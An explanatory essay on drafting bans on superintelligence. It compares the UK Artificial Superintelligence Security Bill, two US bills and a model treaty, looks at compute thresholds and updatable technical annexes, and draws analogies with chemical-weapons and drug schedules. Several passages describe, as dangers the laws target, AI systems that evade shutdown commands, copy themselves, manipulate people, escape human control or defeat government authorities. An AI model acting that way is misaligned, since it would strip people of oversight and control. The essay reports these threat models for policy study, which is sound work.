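# Delegating the Definition of Superintelligence to Expert Bodies with Updatable Technical Annexes

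## Why a ban on superintelligence might leave its thresholds to experts

Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI, means an AI system that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several leading AI companies have made building one their stated goal, and since 2025 a growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators have urged governments to ban it. Whoever drafts such a ban has to decide how much detail to put into the law itself. In one design, a legislature or a group of states in a treaty bans superintelligence in broad words (the general prohibition), and an expert commission keeps a technical annex, a list of tests and measurable thresholds that an engineer or inspector can check. The commission can revise the annex as the technology changes, without a new act or treaty. Treaties on chemical weapons and on drugs already attach revisable lists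 to general duties in roughly this way.

### The call for a ban

The best-known demand for a ban is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The institute counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no earlier open letter on AI safety had drawn a broader group, which includes five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, announced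 the Statement for the institute and reported a US poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while only 5% backed the unregulated status quo. The poll comes from the campaign's organiser, so it deserves some caution.

Both conditions concern the end of the ban. Scientists could report on whether a scientific consensus exists, but public buy-in has to come from voters or their representatives, and a panel of experts cannot certify it for them. The signatories named no body to judge either condition and did not say how to measure "broad" or "strong".

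The Statement's backers also did not settle what the ban covers. The institute's preamble to the Statement describes systems that would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas Hardin, writing for the same institute, put it at "most" cognitive tasks. Hardin's wording would cover a system that beat every living person at two thirds of such tasks, but the preamble's would not. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed the Statement, told the institute that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. These differences matter little in a petition, but in a criminal statute they would determine who goes to prison.

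### Why a legislature struggles to define it

Most definitions compare the machine with people. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) refers to AI agents that can "generally outperform humans" in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, which is looser than the Statement's preamble because it does not require the agent to beat everyone at everything. When the UK's House of Lords debated a moratorium on 29 January 2026, Lord Strasburger spoke of AI "far superior to the best human brains" and Lord Clement-Jones of AI that surpasses human intelligence "across all domains" (Hansard, 2026). A drafter using any of these definitions would still have to specify which humans the AI must outperform, on which tasks, and by what margin.

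Lord Tarassenko preferred a scale from the AI company Google DeepMind. It has five levels, from the ability of an unskilled person to a system that outperforms all human beings, and it separates narrow AI, built for one application, from general AI. According to Tarassenko, AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is already superhuman at that task, so a ban on "superhuman AI" that didn't separate narrow from general AI would outlaw it. But somebody would still have to choose the tasks and mark the answers before a court could use such a scale. *From Slaves to Synths?*, a 2026 paper on legal personality for AI, doubts that law can easily define a threshold of likeness to a human mind "in computational terms".

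Other drafters look at what a system could do to us instead of how it compares with us. Article II of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty, covers any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above ours that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The test in the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill of September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), is a system's capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers both kinds of system: those that match or exceed humans across a broad range of tasks and those that could disempower humanity.

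A definition by power fits the reason for the ban more closely, and it does not cover brilliant but harmless programs. But it cannot be tested directly, because a laboratory cannot let a system try to overthrow a government. The evidence has to come from smaller trials, such as whether the system can break out of a sealed computer network. How much these trials reveal about the larger danger is a scientific judgement, and scientists disagree even about how far away that danger is. Tarassenko told the Lords that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, thinks superintelligence is much nearer than many in the field do, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is a long way off and does not expect language models to lead to it.

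The term "superintelligence" has itself become unreliable. According to The Straits Times' *Trump renames AI ‘super intelligence’ as leaders jostle over dangers*, President Donald Trump announced on 22 September 2026 that the US government would call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official communications. A statute that used the term without defining it could now, on one reading, cover software as simple as a spam filter.

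### What can be measured

Drafters who want something firmer usually reach for training compute or for a capability evaluation.

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers run text or other data through the model and adjust the weights, over and over, until the output improves. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, the speed of a machine. A drafter who mixed up the two would have written a rule about the wrong thing.) For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of weights and by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion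 tokens of data needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or a little more than a one with 24 zeros after it.

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before the run begins, and an inspector can check it roughly from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The model treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. They acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and say they chose low numbers because the consequences of setting them too high could be severe. Two existing models, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, already exceed the upper threshold.

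The relationship between a model's training compute and its capabilities keeps changing. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data make models trained with the same compute more capable every year, so a compute threshold that is cautious today may be lax by the time a treaty enters into force. Andrea Miotti, founder of ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the UK bill, argues in an essay for Persuasion that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor at all.

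A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do by setting it tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a practice network, and recording the share it completes. The score measures dangerous abilities more directly than a count of operations does. But it is available only after the system exists, which is awkward for a law that forbids developing that system. The score also depends on the tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow, and a poor result may only mean that they failed to draw the ability out. Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered the Lords debate, said that the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Tarassenko observed in the same debate that this testing relied on voluntary agreements with the companies. A law that based its threshold on test scores would need a power to make developers hand over their systems.

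### Three ways to draft the ban

A legislature can write a fixed definition of superintelligence into the statute, including numerical thresholds. It can enact an open standard and let courts work out its meaning case by case. Or it can enact a general prohibition and let an expert commission set the thresholds in a technical annex.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) offers a way to compare the costs of these options. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. Rules typically cost more to create because somebody has to find the right answer in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use because anyone planning to act must guess what a court would decide, and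 the court must then work it out.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a rule costs R to write and r to apply in each case, while a standard costs almost nothing to write but s to apply in each case, where s is larger than r. The rule is cheaper overall once there are more than R ÷ (s − r) cases. If the research behind a rule costs £10 million and the rule saves £100,000 per case, it pays for itself after 100 cases. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so 100 cases might take years to arrive, and if the rule's threshold is out of date after two years, the legislature must spend much of the £10 million again. On cost alone, an open standard therefore looks rather good for superintelligence.

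Kaplow's other point, about behaviour, undermines that result. People are more likely to follow a rule whose requirements they can easily find out than a standard whose content is settled only after they have acted. With most laws a late answer is tolerable, because the court can compensate the victim and others can learn from the case. But if a court took up the meaning of "able to defeat human authorities" only after somebody had built such a system, the system might already have defeated the court. A ban on superintelligence therefore needs much of its content in advance, even though the work of specifying it will serve few cases.

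A fixed definition can last. In the Lords debate, Lord Hunt recalled the work of Baroness Warnock, whose committee proposed a 14-day limit for research on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only two days. The limit stayed in place as the technology improved. But it tracks the growth of the embryo itself, and it is measured in days, which are the same length whatever equipment scientists use. A FLOP figure is a proxy for the capability of the finished system, and the capability that a given number of FLOPs produces changes every year. The Warnock example therefore supports settling the moral line early, but gives much less support to fixing a technical figure that only approximates that line.

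A technical annex is meant to give people advance notice of what is forbidden, as a rule does, while being easier to revise. Parliament or Congress decides once what it wants to forbid, and specialists who already follow the field update the figures. These specialists also cost money, and delegating to them does not guarantee speed. Lord Stevenson complained to the Lords that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has to work through codes that take too long to develop and often face legal challenge, because they lack the authority of an act of Parliament. An annex could face the same delays and challenges.

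Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. An annex with a single compute figure is simple and one with forty tests is complicated, but a developer can read either before acting. The simple annex will wrongly cover more large, harmless models and miss more small, dangerous ones.

### A short invented statute

The following text is invented, with arbitrary figures, so that later sections can apply different legal arrangements to the same words. The idea for Clause 1 comes from the UK bill.

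> **Clause 1.** No person may develop an AI system that can defeat human authorities, meaning one that could prevent a government, its courts, its police or its armed forces from carrying out their functions. A person who knowingly breaks this clause commits a crime. **Clause 2.** An expert commission shall keep a technical annex for applying clause 1. The annex shall state one figure for training compute and one score on a named capability evaluation, initially 10²⁷ FLOP and 50 points out of 100. **Clause 3.** The commission may change either figure by publishing the new figure with its reasons. The change takes effect after 90 days unless the legislature rejects it within that time.

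Suppose a company plans to train a model with one trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens of data. Training would take 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company knows in advance that it will stay under the compute figure, but it cannot know whether the finished model will score 49 or 51. The words "for use in applying clause 1" also leave unclear whether a system below both figures is lawful, or whether a prosecutor could still argue that it can defeat human authorities.

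Such an arrangement has to meet four demands, including adaptability and legal certainty. The annex exists for adaptability. The commission must be able to change the thresholds about as fast as the technology changes, including when researchers find a way to reach dangerous capability with little compute. Legal certainty requires that developers can find out in advance what the law forbids. This is harder to provide when a threshold may change every 90 days, because a large training run can last longer than the notice period.

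Delegation raises a question of legitimacy because voters can remove the legislators who enacted clause 1 but not the commissioners. Changing one digit in the annex may shut down a company's main project or permit something that most citizens would reject. Clause 3 gives the legislature a veto, but this helps only if its members understand the changes they are reviewing.

Finally, the commission must resist capture, in which a regulator gradually comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. Many of the people best able to judge whether 50 points is the right score work for AI companies, used to, or may want to. Excluding all of them would leave the commission without enough expertise, so much of the protection has to come from how it appoints members, what interests they must declare, and the right of outsiders to challenge a figure.

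## What the bills and treaty drafts of 2025 and 2026 delegate

A bill in the UK Parliament, two in the US Congress, and the model treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, all from 2025 and 2026, define superintelligence in their own text. They delegate narrower decisions, such as which AI skills count as warning signs or how much training compute brings a developer under the rules. The UK bill and one of the US bills give that power to a member of the government, subject in the UK to some parliamentary control. The other US bill lets a cabinet member propose a change but leaves the decision to Congress. Only the treaty draft gives the power to a technical body.

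### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped the campaign group ControlAI write its bill, according to *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group's short page about the project. The MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026 as a private member's bill, which comes from a backbencher rather than the government. The introduced bill's definition, as quoted by Mondaq, matches the one in ControlAI's May 2026 draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, except that "capabilities" has become "capability". The section numbers below are from the May draft.

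Section 3 defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can defeat or sideline the "relevant human authorities", which are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Parliament and the courts are not on the list, so a system that could paralyse only the courts would probably fall outside the ban. The section sets no numerical threshold and gives ministers no power to amend it, so the court would have to decide what the words meant if a case came to trial.

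Most of the bill deals with precursors to superintelligence, because nobody can safely test whether a system would defeat the army. The bill divides these precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and the Home Secretary specifies each in regulations.

A precursor resource is a measurable input essential to AI development. The Home Secretary must list compute and may add others. Unlike the other three texts, the draft has no FLOP figure. It defines compute as the capacity of specialised AI chips and puts the duties on those who supply it. A cloud company designated by the Home Secretary would have to record who its customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, as far as it knows, what they use it for.

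Precursor skills are AI capabilities whose growth suggests that superintelligence is getting nearer. The Home Secretary must list four of them: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. The draft itself defines all four, and each definition requires that the system be able to act with no more than nominal human direction.

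Accelerants are research aims that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The list of accelerants must include automated AI research, in which AI systems choose the goals or methods of the work without a person approving those choices before each important stage.

So Parliament would set the first version of the list, and the minister's real discretion would be in adding to it. To add a skill, the minister would need a vote of approval in Parliament (the affirmative procedure). New resources would go through the negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless Parliament annuls them. ControlAI evidently meant new accelerants to need a vote as well, but section 6(5) of the May draft applies the affirmative procedure to "regulations under subsection (5)", which refers to itself, while the power to add accelerants is in subsection (4). Read literally, the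 draft would let the minister add accelerants without a vote. The mistake is easy to correct, but it affects who controls part of the criminal law.

#### How an addition to the list changes the crime

Section 7 makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Activities designed to facilitate it include any designed to materially improve a precursor skill, and any that match the description of an accelerant. If the Home Secretary added self-replication (the ability of an AI system to copy itself onto other machines) to the precursor skills and Parliament agreed, a company that deliberately trained a model to copy itself better would be committing the offence. The prosecution would apparently not have to prove that the company wanted superintelligence or that the model came close to it. An individual could go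 to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

The regulations also make recklessness easier to prove. A person commits the offence by disregarding a substantial risk of developing superintelligence, and under section 8 the court must presume such a risk if the person's work has materially improved a precursor skill. If the person also skipped a precaution prescribed by the Home Secretary, and the lapse was materially connected to the risk, recklessness is established unless there is evidence to the contrary. Because a minister's list can both widen the offence and make it easier to prove, the bill raises a serious question of fair notice (whether people can know in advance what the criminal law forbids).

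#### Thresholds as evidence

Section 13 comes closest to a technical annex. It requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions against improving the precursor skills, in regulations that may name evaluation methods, thresholds or indicators. A result above the threshold counts as evidence of a material improvement, "but not conclusive evidence".

Under the draft, an improvement is material if a person with relevant expertise in evaluating AI would see a meaningful increase in the skill. Regulations could treat a gain of ten points on a named hacking test as an indication of material improvement, but the score would not be decisive. A company whose model gained twelve points could still call experts to testify that the test was easy to game, and a prosecutor could still argue that the test had missed something if the model gained only eight. A fixed cut-off would make planning easier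 for developers, but it would also let them avoid the rule by training a model to stop just short of it.

Experts therefore matter a great deal under this bill, but mainly as sources of evidence. The draft neither sets up an expert commission nor requires the minister to consult one. The minister need only "have regard to" the best available scientific and technical evidence. In practice the Home Secretary would surely ask the AI Security Institute for advice, but could ignore it without breaking any provision of the draft.

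Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary must lay a precautionary assessment before Parliament. It must describe how AI work could improve a precursor skill, explain how each precaution is meant to reduce that risk, and give reasons for thinking the precautions are sufficient and go no further than necessary. The minister must review it at least every six months. This imposes some discipline, because the timetable is demanding by the standards of British legislation and the assessment would create a public record that critics could challenge. But the same minister writes both the regulations and the case for them, and the negative procedure applies. Parliament would have to vote to add a new skill, but not to change the test score that indicates progress in that skill, even though the score could easily matter more to an AI company.

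The precautions must cover the listed skills and other capabilities likely to carry over into them. A model that gets better at ordinary programming will often get better at hacking too, so regulations under section 13 could affect the main commercial use of many AI systems. The draft requires the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk, which leaves the Home Secretary to decide what level of ordinary programming skill is too risky.

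In an emergency, the Home Secretary could act without a threshold. Section 29 would let the minister order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months on a reasonable belief that a precursor skill is approaching a level that poses a material risk to national security, even if the developer has broken no rule. The minister could renew the order after giving Parliament reasons, but would not have to publish reasons for the first order. The minister could act faster than any commission, but the power would leave a very large technical judgement to one politician.

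#### The government's response

More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government answered that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first debate on principle, for Friday 13 November 2026, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it. Five days later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the first of its kind. That would be odd if the House had debated a ban on superintelligence the Friday before. Private members' bills often fail because time runs out before MPs reach them, and that may have happened here.

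Burnham has since moved closer to the campaigners' view of the danger but has not adopted their remedy. In a 10 Downing Street press release of 1 December 2026, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he warned that AI systems might soon build their successors with little or no human involvement. He called for an international agreement at the G20 on four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. An expert body would then be writing technical standards, but there would be no statutory prohibition for them to apply to.

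### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, about three weeks before he introduced it, and its definition of superintelligence changed in between. The earlier summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the sponsors' press release as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that could destroy or disempower humanity would still count, whatever its general ability.

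Small wording changes like this may decide whether a future AI system is legal. Sanders and Casar made this one themselves, and under their approach elected politicians would also make any later change to the definition.

The bill also restricts advanced AI systems. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally defines these as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had made its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one.

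The ban on superintelligence is permanent and contains no compute figure, but the temporary pause depends on a compute threshold. If the secretary raised the threshold to 10²⁶, developers of many large models could resume work, but superintelligence would remain illegal even if built with 10²⁴. The power to adjust the threshold therefore affects the pause and the licensing that follows it. This is less dangerous than a power to redefine the ban, though it still matters to AI companies. The Standard mentions no vote in Congress on the yearly adjustment. If none is needed, this is the widest power to change a number that any of the three bills gives to one official.

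Besides the general ban and the number, the American bill prohibits systems with dangerous "precursor" characteristics, the Hong Kong news site HK01 reported in *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*. Examples include evading a shutdown command, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, helping to design nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and improving themselves repeatedly. The list overlaps considerably with the British one. But ControlAI's draft punishes deliberate work that improves a skill, whereas the American bill, on HK01's account, bans any system that has the trait. A laboratory could therefore have an illegal model without ever having meant to teach it to evade shutdown.

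When Sanders introduced the bill, he said that the country's most knowledgeable scientists would develop its safety rules. The summary that he and Casar published describes a smaller role for experts. An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board would give the department independent scientific and technical advice, but the department would write and enforce the rules. The president would appoint the department's secretary, who could raise the threshold even if the board recommended lowering it.

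According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department would be able to inspect models before their release and order developers to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Companies would need its permission both to develop the larger models and to deploy them.

The pause lasts until the department is fully staffed and has its rules in place, so its length could depend on budgets and appointments at least as much as on any scientific finding about safety. A Congress that refused to fund the department would prolong the pause, perhaps for years, without voting to extend it. An administration that disliked the pause could try to shorten it by filling the posts quickly and writing lax rules.

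Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. Both went to committee and were still there in November, according to Tom's Guide. In September the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the legislation as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. HK01 reported that the Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters in the House, urged her party to take it up on the first day of the new Congress. The sponsors would have to introduce it again, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. They would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

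### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a much more cautious bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced AI system, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless they take part. A developer who broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill does not ban superintelligence.

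The bill nevertheless defines superintelligence, and in more detail than the Sanders-Casar summary does. A system must have, or be easy to modify to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, it matches or exceeds humans in most domains, and it could alter itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control. The bill does not forbid building such a system. Department of Energy staff would use the definition to help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, and would draw up options for dealing with it, including nationalisation.

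The Energy Secretary may propose an entirely new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system", and could, for example, replace the compute threshold with a score on a capability evaluation. The new definition takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. Like an ordinary statute, the resolution must pass both chambers and then needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

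The 10²⁶ figure would probably stay where it is. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and a divided Congress could easily let seven years pass without agreeing on a replacement. Hawley and Blumenthal knew that such figures become outdated, since their bill would require the department to propose "adaptive governance strategies" that account for better algorithms. The department would have to submit its first plan within 360 days and update it at least every year, but Congress could ignore its advice.

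Much of the testing would be classified, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the threshold had become too high. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, showed no action by June 2026 beyond the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

### The model treaty

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues comes closest to a general prohibition with a technical annex. Its stated purpose is broad, to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, but the limits governments would have to enforce are numerical. A technical body set up under the agreement can change those limits without a new treaty.

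The treaty caps a training run at 10²⁴ FLOP and sets a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training. Post-training is further training after the main run, for instance to make a model better at long chains of reasoning. Without the second cap, a developer could take a strong existing model, such as the publicly downloadable DeepSeek-R1, and keep improving it in steps far too small to exceed the first cap.

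The draft treaty would also stop research on better training algorithms, more efficient AI chips, and methods of training a model across many scattered computers, since such distributed training would make a secret project harder to detect. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given capability, a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations permits what used to take 2 × 10²⁴, and the technical body would have to lower the ceiling to 5 × 10²³ to keep it as strict as before. Restricting research therefore reduces how often the body has to revise its thresholds.

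Restrictions on research are much harder to put into numbers than limits on compute. An inspector can check how much compute a training run used, but whether a mathematics paper contains a better training algorithm is a matter of interpretation, and even its author may not know. The treaty also has its technical body keep the boundaries of restricted research up to date. This gives the body more power than updating the FLOP figures does, because it lets the body affect what scientists may study, and its decisions would be harder for outsiders to check.

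The treaty is a proposal by researchers, so it is still unknown whether governments would accept such a body. Legislators wrote or sponsored the other three texts, none of which gives a committee of experts final authority over any decision. Perhaps the legislators expected voters to object, or they wanted to keep the power themselves.

### The same training run under four texts

The compute thresholds in the treaty and the two American bills are each a factor of ten apart. Take a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data. By the formula of six times weights times tokens, it needs

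6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The treaty would prohibit this run. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause it and later require a licence, while under S. 2938 the developer could carry on as before. In the UK, the legal question would be whether the developer was trying to improve a precursor skill, and the number would not matter in itself.

Across these texts, the lowest training-run threshold comes with a prohibition and the highest with compulsory testing. The thresholds seem to reflect how worried each group of drafters was at least as much as any measurement of where the danger begins. An expert commission that inherited one of these thresholds would also inherit the drafters' judgement.

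| Text | Who defines superintelligence | What the threshold or list does | Who can change it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (May 2026 draft) | Parliament, in section 3 | Listed precursors widen the offence; test thresholds are evidence only | The Home Secretary; Parliament must approve new skills and can annul most other regulations | Introduced September 2026; the government does not support it |
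| Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | 10²⁵ operations triggers a pause, then licensing | The secretary of a new department, every year, with an advisory board | In committee in November 2026 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal S. 2938 | Congress, but without a ban | More than 10²⁶ operations triggers compulsory testing | The Energy Secretary proposes; Congress must enact the change | In committee, with no further action by June 2026 |
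| Model treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | The states that join | Bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³, and restricts some research | The treaty's technical body | Researchers' proposal |

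## What legal effect a list has on a general prohibition

Clause 2 of the invented statute leaves open how the annex affects clause 1. There are four main possibilities, and which one applies can decide whether a developer goes to prison.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and it scores 60, exceeding both figures in the annex. If the annex is exhaustive, only systems that exceed the figures are illegal, and this developer has broken the law even if the model could not defeat anyone. If the annex only gives examples, this developer is still guilty, but a court can also apply the general words directly and convict someone whose system stays under the figures. The annex can instead create a presumption, so that the court assumes the model can defeat human authorities unless the developer shows that it can't. (The EU AI Act attaches a presumption to a compute figure, but uses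 it to regulate models rather than ban them.) Or the annex can only require the developer to declare the model and let inspectors test it. The developer would then be guilty only if the prosecution proved that the model met clause 1.

A real annex may mix these effects, as the skill list and test thresholds in ControlAI's draft of the UK bill do.

### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, combines a very broad ban with a list that mainly triggers inspection. Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. All toxic chemicals, and the ingredients used to make them, count as chemical weapons "except where intended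 for purposes not prohibited under this Convention".

Four groups of purposes are permitted: peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. The types and quantities of the chemical must also be consistent with the purpose. A laboratory could plausibly keep a few grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks, but several tonnes would be inconsistent with that purpose.

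Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. It means that an unlisted chemical can be a chemical weapon. Tear gas, for example, is a riot control agent, which the Convention defines as a chemical that is not in any Schedule and whose irritating effects soon wear off. Police may use it against a riot. But if an army uses it as a method of warfare, it is a chemical weapon, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains.

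The Convention's three Schedules are in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, along with guidelines for deciding what belongs in each:

- Schedule 1 is for chemicals with little or no permitted use that states have developed or used as weapons, or that pose a high risk because, for example, they closely resemble a listed agent. It includes ricin, a poison from castor beans.
- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities.
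- Schedule 3 is for chemicals that have served as weapons, or otherwise pose a risk, but that industry may produce in large commercial quantities.

The guidelines are criteria to "take into account", so they leave room for judgement. Where a chemical is listed depends on how useful it is to ordinary industry as well as how deadly it is.

The drafters anticipated the confusion that clause 2 of the invented statute would cause, and stated in the annex that the Schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The Schedules have a stronger effect in one part of the treaty, which classes equipment that makes a Schedule 1 chemical, with some exceptions, as a chemical weapons production facility. But that part also covers equipment that makes any other chemical suitable for weapons, if the country has no permitted use for more than a tonne of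 it a year.

### What adding Novichok changed

In March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. A second exposure in Amesbury that June killed one person. The UK government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not list the agent at the time, but it was still a chemical weapon under the Convention because it was used to poison people.

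In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two large families of these agents to Schedule 1. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia called the proposal politically motivated and, at the end of November, proposed five groups of chemicals of its own. The OPCW's Executive Council backed the Western proposal and rejected the Russian one, largely because the organisation's technical staff had found that one of the five groups did not meet the guidelines. Russia objected to the Western text but changed its position after other states accepted a modified version of its list, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

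On 27 November 2019 the member states adopted both packages by consensus. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) contains the two Western families, and the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) contains the four remaining Russian groups. One of those four groups consists of carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent. These were the first changes to the Schedules since the treaty took effect.

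Costanzi Research, a chemistry group that studies the Schedules, says the change brought the agents under the Convention's verification and declaration rules, which are especially strict for Schedule 1. A state now had to declare any laboratory working on one of the agents and accept inspection. The OPCW could also add reference data on the agents to its central database, which helps its laboratories identify a sample after an attack.

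The two Western families are enormous. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, worked out how many molecules fit the description, which leaves four side groups of each molecule open. There are 879 carbon chains, branched ones included, with between one and ten carbon atoms. Two of the positions can take any of these or a single hydrogen atom, so each has 880 options. The other two positions are on the same nitrogen atom, where the order makes no difference, so they have 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 combinations. Multiplying these together gives

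880 × 880 × 386,760 ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ molecules,

even without counting ring-shaped groups. The Russian text covered only seven molecules of the same two kinds. Russia complained that the Western families would include substances of fairly low toxicity, and it may well have been right.

The expanded list covered three hundred billion molecules but still left some nerve agents out. In August 2020, about two months after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok nerve agent. It combined features of two of the new entries but belonged to neither. It was still a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until the end of 2019, concludes that no list will ever be complete.

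### Designing around the drug schedules

Most drug laws ban only, or almost only, the substances they list. In the United States, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970 puts drugs into schedules, and a substance in none of them is usually legal unless some other rule applies. A chemist can therefore alter a few atoms of a banned drug and sell the result until the authorities add it to a schedule.

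Fentanyl, a powerful painkiller with accepted medical uses, shows how quickly this can happen. According to the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA's) *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), a chemical relative called acetyl fentanyl reached the illegal market in 2013. The DEA banned it, and new relatives followed. From 2015 to 1 February 2018, the DEA temporarily banned 17 of them, roughly one every two months, and while reviewing them it collected reports of at least 492 overdose deaths. A regulator can hardly list a substance it has never seen, so the DEA listed each drug only after it was on sale.

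On 6 February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class defined by chemical structure, instead of one by one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). Congress later made the ban permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act. The authorities may publish a list of substances in the class, but the list only illustrates the ban. A substance that fits the definition is illegal even if the list leaves it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*.

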